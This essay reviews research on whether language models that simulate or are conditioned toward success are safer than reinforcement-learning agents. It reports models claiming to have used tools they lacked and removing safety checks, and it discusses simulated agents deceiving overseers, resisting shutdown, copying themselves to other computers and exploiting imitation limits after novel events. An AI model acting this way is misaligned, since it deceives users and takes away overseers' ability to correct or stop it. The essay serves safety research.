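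Neither model gave a misaligned answer to any of the 44 prompts. But in narrower tests, both were more deceptive than their honest counterparts. They more often claimed to have answered questions that required tools they didn't have. They were also more likely to sabotage oversight, for instance by removing safety checks that slowed down a program they had to speed up. The toxic persona was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its honest counterpart, but less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

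The reward-hacking data that Tan and colleagues used did cause broad misalignment, so the result depends on the examples and the measure. Wang and colleagues, who marked answers more strictly than Betley's team had, trained a version of GPT-4o without safety training to reward-hack. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 7% to as much as three times that level, but only in areas where it already misbehaved.

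These findings show that one kind of dishonest conduct can bring others with it. They provide little evidence about a wish for reward, because several kinds of character would act this way. A character that wants the highest score would remove the safety checks, but so would one that takes the instruction to speed up the program too literally, or one that cuts corners. The efficiency gain in the oversight test was the task itself, so that test doesn't offer the choice between reward and task that Turner's test requires.

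Under the persona selection model, a language model conditioned on success could plausibly simulate a character who cuts corners. Human writing contains many people who cheat in exams to avoid work or to please a parent, and fewer who value the mark for its own sake. Stories about AI contain more characters that crave reward, so the motive the model takes on may depend on whether it interprets the cheat as a person or a machine.

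Researchers could use control tokens to test conditioning on success itself. They would label each transcript of a programming task by whether it passed an automatic grader, keep the transcripts that passed by cheating, train a model on the labeled set, and then prompt it with the token for a pass. If the model cheated more on harder tasks, that would not reveal a motive, because the arithmetic of the Shutdown Game implies that any accurate predictor would do the same.

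An experiment that separates a habit of cheating from a wish for the score would have to offer a way to get the score that appears in none of the transcripts, such as a file that records the grade directly. A character that wants the score should use the file, even on easy tasks it could solve honestly, while a model that has only learned which tricks go with passing should ignore it. Whether the character leaves the task undone in exchange for the grade, or finishes the task when no grade is on offer, would then show whether it values the grade or the task.

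## Is a simulated optimizer safer than a trained one?

Even if such an experiment found that a model asked for success acts like an agent that wants the score, a developer might still prefer that model to a network that reinforcement learning had trained to want the score. Siméon Campos, founder of the AI risk-management organization SaferAI, took this view in *How would a language model become goal directed*, the forum thread where Christiano listed his five routes. He gave Decision Transformers about a 45% chance of being a much safer method than reinforcement learning.

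Campos's reason was that the user asks for a high return only at run time, so the capable agent exists only in the simulation, and the network's only preference is for an accurate continuation. Reinforcement learning instead pushes the whole network towards whatever earns a high return. He thought a network trained this way would more easily become such an agent than simulate one. The network would then have its own preferences and a reason to plan far ahead and act in unfamiliar ways. He called these distinctions fuzzy.

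Martín Soto replied that a simulated optimizer is almost as big a problem as a trained one. The simulated agent could treat both the network and the outside world as its environment. It might deceive people so that the network keeps simulating it, and seek power in the outside world. Soto agreed that the extra barrier between the agent and the network might make this less likely. But he expected the barrier between the network and the world to be much harder to cross, so he did not count on the extra protection.

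Soto is clearly right about a single run. The user's program carries out the predicted actions, and a robot arm moves the same way whether the network wants something or only predicts an agent that does. He also claims that the agent would work to keep itself simulated, but for that it would have to know it is in a simulation. Records of Breakout games contain no evidence of this, but text can. janus, who has often steered GPT's characters until they noticed their situation, found that the model's output sometimes reveals the simulation, for instance by getting stuck in a loop. janus is therefore pessimistic about any safety plan that depends on powerful characters not knowing they are simulated, and more so the longer they run on their own.

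### A network with nothing to protect

Campos's argument is stronger on what happens outside a single run, such as when someone wants to switch the system off. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, by the pseudonymous researcher porby, develops this point. A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. porby accepts that a predicted text can follow a cunning plan from start to finish. But for the network itself to pursue a goal, it would have to slant its predictions towards some outcome. This would make them less accurate, so an ideal predictor never does it.

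As janus also argued, such a predictor has no preference about the off switch or about whether its simulated agent continues, and the ordinary program that runs it can stop. In *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, Raymond D (2024) argues more narrowly that an agent built by conditioning a predictor won't resist certain kinds of shutdown. The Shutdown Game showed that whether the agent resists depends on how unlikely the requested success is.

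porby concedes that a predictor can still write covertly dangerous instructions, and that following them would be as disastrous as following those of a trained agent. But he thinks a predictor is less likely to get there by accident. A strong optimizer with a slightly wrong reward function will find the flaw, whereas someone would have to condition a predictor very badly, with no safeguards around it. He also expects a predictor to be easier to inspect, because it has no reason to disguise its own workings. If it is predicting a traitor, the treachery should be there in its activations for researchers to find. The toxic persona that OpenAI's researchers located inside GPT-4o gives this some support, although GPT-4o is not a pure predictor.

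All of this assumes that the network only predicts. Researchers can test that by comparing its predictions with what actually happens, because a network with aims must slant its predictions somewhere. A small slant might be hard to tell from ordinary errors, as porby recognizes, but the slant is sometimes large in commercial models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that fine-tuning had made the model's stated probabilities less accurate on an exam-style test, which porby calls an odd side effect rather than proof of a goal. The coin-flip experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is stronger evidence of a goal, because the slant favoured the task that the Assistant prefers.

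### Staying close to what people do

Sam Marks's argument in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* depends less on the network's goals than on its training records. Suppose the people in the records of a household task never knock over a vase, because everyone knows not to, and the reward counts only finished chores. A model trained on those records will probably avoid breaking vases, because doing so would be unlike anything it has seen. It also breaks none while learning, because it learns from stored records instead of by trial and error. Marks expects such a model to similarly avoid reward hacking, deception and resisting shutdown.

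He offers this as a sketch that deserves experiments, and he acknowledges limits. People must be able to demonstrate the task safely, even if badly, which seems feasible for tending a kitchen or running a company but less so for managing a smart power grid. The model will also not get much beyond the best human performance.

Marks's caveats concern how far "close to the records" can be trusted:

- A model may behave strangely in strange situations. He takes some comfort from the image generator DALL-E 2, which still produced normal-looking pictures when users typed gibberish.
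- The network may represent human behaviour in an unexpected way. If it did so by planning three steps ahead, a small change could make it plan four.
- Bad behaviour may differ very little from good behaviour, and so appear suddenly.
- Nothing in the method rules out a network that has hidden aims and predicts well to conceal them.

The third caveat seems the most serious for programming. An honest solution and one that simply returns the answer the test expects can differ by a single line, so resembling human code offers little protection, particularly as some human programmers cheat in the same way.

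### A goal written in English

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend one kind of simulated agent, which they call a language agent. An ordinary program stores the agent's beliefs, desires and plans in a file as plain sentences. It repeatedly queries a language model about what an agent with those beliefs and desires would do, then carries out the answer. In their main example, a simulated town, the character Sam Moore wakes up wanting to run for office, and by evening the whole town is discussing his chances.

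Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with cases where reinforcement learning went wrong. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot flipped the brick over instead. A language agent would receive the instruction in English, and its language model can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it. Another program, rewarded for opening chests with keys, kept collecting keys it didn't need. A language agent can work out that spare keys are worthless. Because a language agent's plans are written in sentences, people or weaker AI systems can also read them and stop the bad ones.

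They start from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that implies about a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, given that someone builds AI of human-level generality. Language agents would cut this to 0.05% if the "very substantial" reductions they argue for are tenfold, and to 1.9% if the reductions are only twofold. The two results differ only because of the factors they chose, so the numbers illustrate the size of their claim but aren't evidence for it.

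Goldstein contrasted language agents with Gato, a DeepMind network that learned to play games and control a robot. Gwern Branwen replied in a forum discussion that they are the same thing, a transformer that imitates recorded behaviour given a goal. He argued that writing the goal in English changes nothing, because a story about a recipe that ends in a delicious meal is also a record of actions followed by a reward. He and Shawn Presser had trained GPT-2 to play chess from reward-labelled games in January 2020, before the Decision Transformer appeared. One of the philosophers replied that Branwen had missed the point, since the safety comes from the program around the model. Another participant disagreed, arguing that the model supplies all the agency.

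Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have the stronger argument about the Lego brick. The reward there was a number that measured the wrong thing, and stating the goal in a sentence avoids that error. But Branwen is right that the sentence still only conditions a predictor. A model told that Sam Moore wants to win will simulate some candidate who wants to win, but the file that records his goals doesn't specify what he would do to achieve them. Even if the file is an accurate and complete record of his goals, the simulated candidate could still be unscrupulous.

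They also consider a language model with secret goals. They argue that such a model would not know its answers were steering an agent, and that it could carry out a long plan only by writing it into a memory that people can read. The first argument fitted models that only predicted text. It is weaker now because developers train models specifically to act as agents, which gives current models ample opportunity to recognize the situation.

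### How firmly an imitator holds an agent

Marks and Branwen both treat imitation as shaping the agent, for better or worse. Developers often use it to constrain a model, by training the model for reward and penalizing it for moving away from an imitator of human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examine how well that constraint works when the agent is very capable.

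An agent can match an imitator of a person and still do things the person would never do. Suppose a trusted operator would never disable an alarm. An imitator that has seen a finite number of records can't be sure of this, so it gives disabling the alarm a probability of, say, 0.1%. An agent that disables the alarm 0.1% of the time then matches the imitator perfectly.

Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can exploit the gap by waiting for something new to happen. For example, one theory of an office worker might be that she answers her email sensibly, and another that she does so until the first power cut and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If there has never been a power cut, the two theories have predicted every email equally well. An ideal Bayesian imitator gives the simpler theory more weight, but it can't dismiss the other, which is longer only by the description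 of the power cut, the reward and the switch. If those took 20 bits to write down, the second theory would keep at least about a millionth of the weight of the first.

A probability of one in a million would be safe if someone merely sampled from the imitator. But Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that seeks reward under a limit on how far it can depart from the imitator, measured by the KL divergence in nats. Behaving like something the imitator gives a probability of one in a million uses about 14 nats. The agent uses them once, after the power cut. From then on it acts as the strange theory predicts, and further reward-seeking adds almost nothing to the divergence. They prove more generally that after any unprecedented event, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward with a divergence limited by the length of such a description, however well-behaved the imitated person was.

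More training data hardly helps. Once the simplest surprises have appeared in the data, the agent has to wait for a more complex one, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining surprise grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering road conditions that enormous datasets never covered.

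The theorem doesn't imply that every budget fails. Code for a reward-seeking search would presumably take far more than 20 bits, and a budget well below its length might hold. But the budget has to cover the agent's whole lifetime. Even a limit of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens, enough to allow a switch whose description is about 1,440 bits long, or 180 characters of program.

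This affects conditioning as well as fine-tuning. Conditioning on an event of probability p moves the distribution over complete records by exactly log(1/p) nats, so asking for a one-in-22,000 success moves it by about 10 nats. The earlier limit on harm, P(H)/p, has the same weakness, because P(H) is the probability the predictor assigns to the harm, which in a new situation may be well above the rate at which people would cause it.

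### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a real language model, the open-weight Mixtral, which played both teacher and student in a conversation. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning to make the student's replies sound positive, as judged by a small sentiment classifier, and gave it a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. It used most of the budget on the first few, after which Mixtral predicted more of them from the pattern, so continuing used almost no more of the budget. The student also began sending empty replies, which count as neutral and earn half the maximum reward. The teacher then switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the untrained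 model's better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the trained teacher had almost certainly diverged more from people than from the model of people. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

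The experiment supports the part of the argument that says simple behaviour is easy to reach. As Cohen and colleagues say, it doesn't test the more alarming part, that seeking reward is itself simple. Silence was an easy pattern that happened to earn reward. Still, the experiment helps explain why DALL-E 2's good behaviour on gibberish is limited comfort, since nobody was rewarding DALL-E 2 for finding its oddities.

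Cohen and colleagues propose, as a remedy, an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of its most credible theories about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three theories put an action at 20%, 5% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The leftover probability goes to asking a human. With high probability the true theory is in the set, so an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the person. The requests become rarer over time, but the method as defined takes far too much computation to run, and nobody knows a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues also expect it to limit how far the agent can go beyond people.

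### What wears the advantages away

A simulated agent is easiest to control when each request starts afresh, and harder over long runs. porby describes the agent implied by the second step of a text as a successor to the agent implied by the first. The hundredth successor may not resemble the original, because each step conditions on whatever the earlier ones produced. The same thing happened on a small scale in the silent teacher example, where a few unlikely replies at the start changed what was likely for the rest of the conversation.

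A notes file gives a model memory beyond the text in front of it, so a simulated agent's aims can survive the end of a scene. The characters janus described seemed transient because their aims ended with the scene. Readable notes help people supervise the agent, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say, but they are less useful as an off switch. When someone suggested that freezing the memory file would amount to shutting a language agent down, Branwen pointed out that the agent could still act on what the file already contained, for instance by writing a program that copies it to other computers.

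Tools let a simulated agent have effects outside the simulation. If a user deletes the prompt, the simulated agent is gone and the network has no goal of preserving it, but a program that the agent started an hour ago is still running. Tools also weaken the limit on harm, because it then applies only to each decision separately.

Training the model on its own output does the most damage, because it shifts the base distribution towards the simulated agent's behaviour. Without this training, the model returns to ordinary behaviour when a user stops asking for high scores. Marks accepts that a model trained this way for long enough could come to treat broken vases and deception as both normal and well rewarded.

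His safeguard, a fixed share of human records in the training data, kept disconnection down in the mild Shutdown Game but not in the severe one. In general, when a share s of the records always comes from people, retraining lets a rare behaviour take over only if it makes success more than about 1/(1 − s) times as likely. If half the records are human, the threshold is two. A trick that 1% of people use then settles at about 3% if it makes success 1.5 times as likely, but climbs to about 89% if it makes success ten times as likely.

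Raising the human share to 90% lifts the threshold to ten for good ideas as well as cheats. A legitimate new technique that triples the success rate would stay rare for the same reason that a moderately useful cheat would. Marks makes the general point that a model that stays closer to human records is safer but discovers less.

The safeguard has another gap. The human share holds across the dataset as a whole, but people's records cover only the situations people get into. If the model's own actions lead it somewhere no person has been, such as an administrator's account that no human player ever opened, then every record from that situation comes from the model, and the human half of the data has no influence there. Cohen and colleagues also expect an imitator to be least reliable in such unprecedented situations.

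Marks proposed experiments to measure how quickly a model starts to game its reward. In one small test world, an agent that is supposed to water tomatoes can put a bucket on its head so that every tomato appears watered. The model would first train on human demonstrations that don't use the bucket, then learn from its own runs, while researchers watched whether it began using the trick in brief, partial attempts or all at once. A gradual start would give people time to intervene.

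### Predicting without imitating anyone

Each of these problems begins with a model that predicts agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it or trying to imitate or please people. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include an explicit measure of uncertainty.

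When asked whether a bridge is safe, a language model predicts what someone would write next, and that person may be careless or lying. Scientist AI is meant to estimate the probability that the bridge is safe. If that works, its answer doesn't depend on who the author might be, which removes the worry that a very impressive answer comes from a malign author. Careful conditioning still relies on a simulated author and tries to make a good one more likely.

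Bengio and colleagues want to use such a system to help human researchers, including those working on AI safety, and as a guardrail on agents that others build anyway. A guardrail would presumably estimate the chance that an agent's next action does harm and block the action if the chance is too high. They invoke the precautionary principle and argue for a research direction, but they don't present a working system to test.

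Christiano's fifth route, an outer program that picks actions by their predicted consequences, would work very well with a truthful predictor, so the safety of the design depends on what people attach to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a system built only to answer questions might develop goals unexpectedly as it improves, so they would rather invest in agents whose goals are written down. The training data are also a difficulty, because most of what is known about the world reaches a model through people's writing, and a system has to model a liar to discount the liar's testimony.

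### After heavy reinforcement learning

The person who had asked the forum how a language model could ever become an agent returned to the thread in 2026 and called the answer "blindingly obvious". By then developers were routinely connecting language models to tools and training them at length with reinforcement learning. Cohen and colleagues had written in 2024 that every cutting-edge language model was a reinforcement learning agent kept close to a predictor.

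So Campos's comparison does not clearly apply to the leading systems. He compared a network that only simulates an agent with one that training had turned into an agent, and these systems have been trained both as predictors and on reward. They can simulate many characters, so a prompt can still call up the wrong one. Reward has also shaped them directly, so nobody can assume that the network is indifferent to the outcome. The usual constraint may also be weaker than it looks. When Cohen and colleagues tried the standard penalty, a fixed amount per token, any strategy with a high enough reward outweighed it, and a heavier penalty stopped the agent from learning at all. They had to build a hard budget into the network instead.

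The strength of the case for predictors depends on what reinforcement learning does to the network. If it mainly selects among characters the model already knew, as the "bad boy persona" in o3-mini suggests, people can still ask which character the model is simulating and look for the answer in its activations. If it instead creates goals that belong to no character, porby's argument that the network has nothing to hide no longer applies.

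In 2022, Marks called ordinary reinforcement learning the obvious way to lift a conditioned model above human performance, but thought it would probably ruin the safety advantages of conditioning. Developers have since used it. Testing whether conditioning alone is safer at the same level of ability would require a purely conditioned model as capable as the leading systems, but on robot benchmarks such models already trail methods that learn the value of actions from reward.
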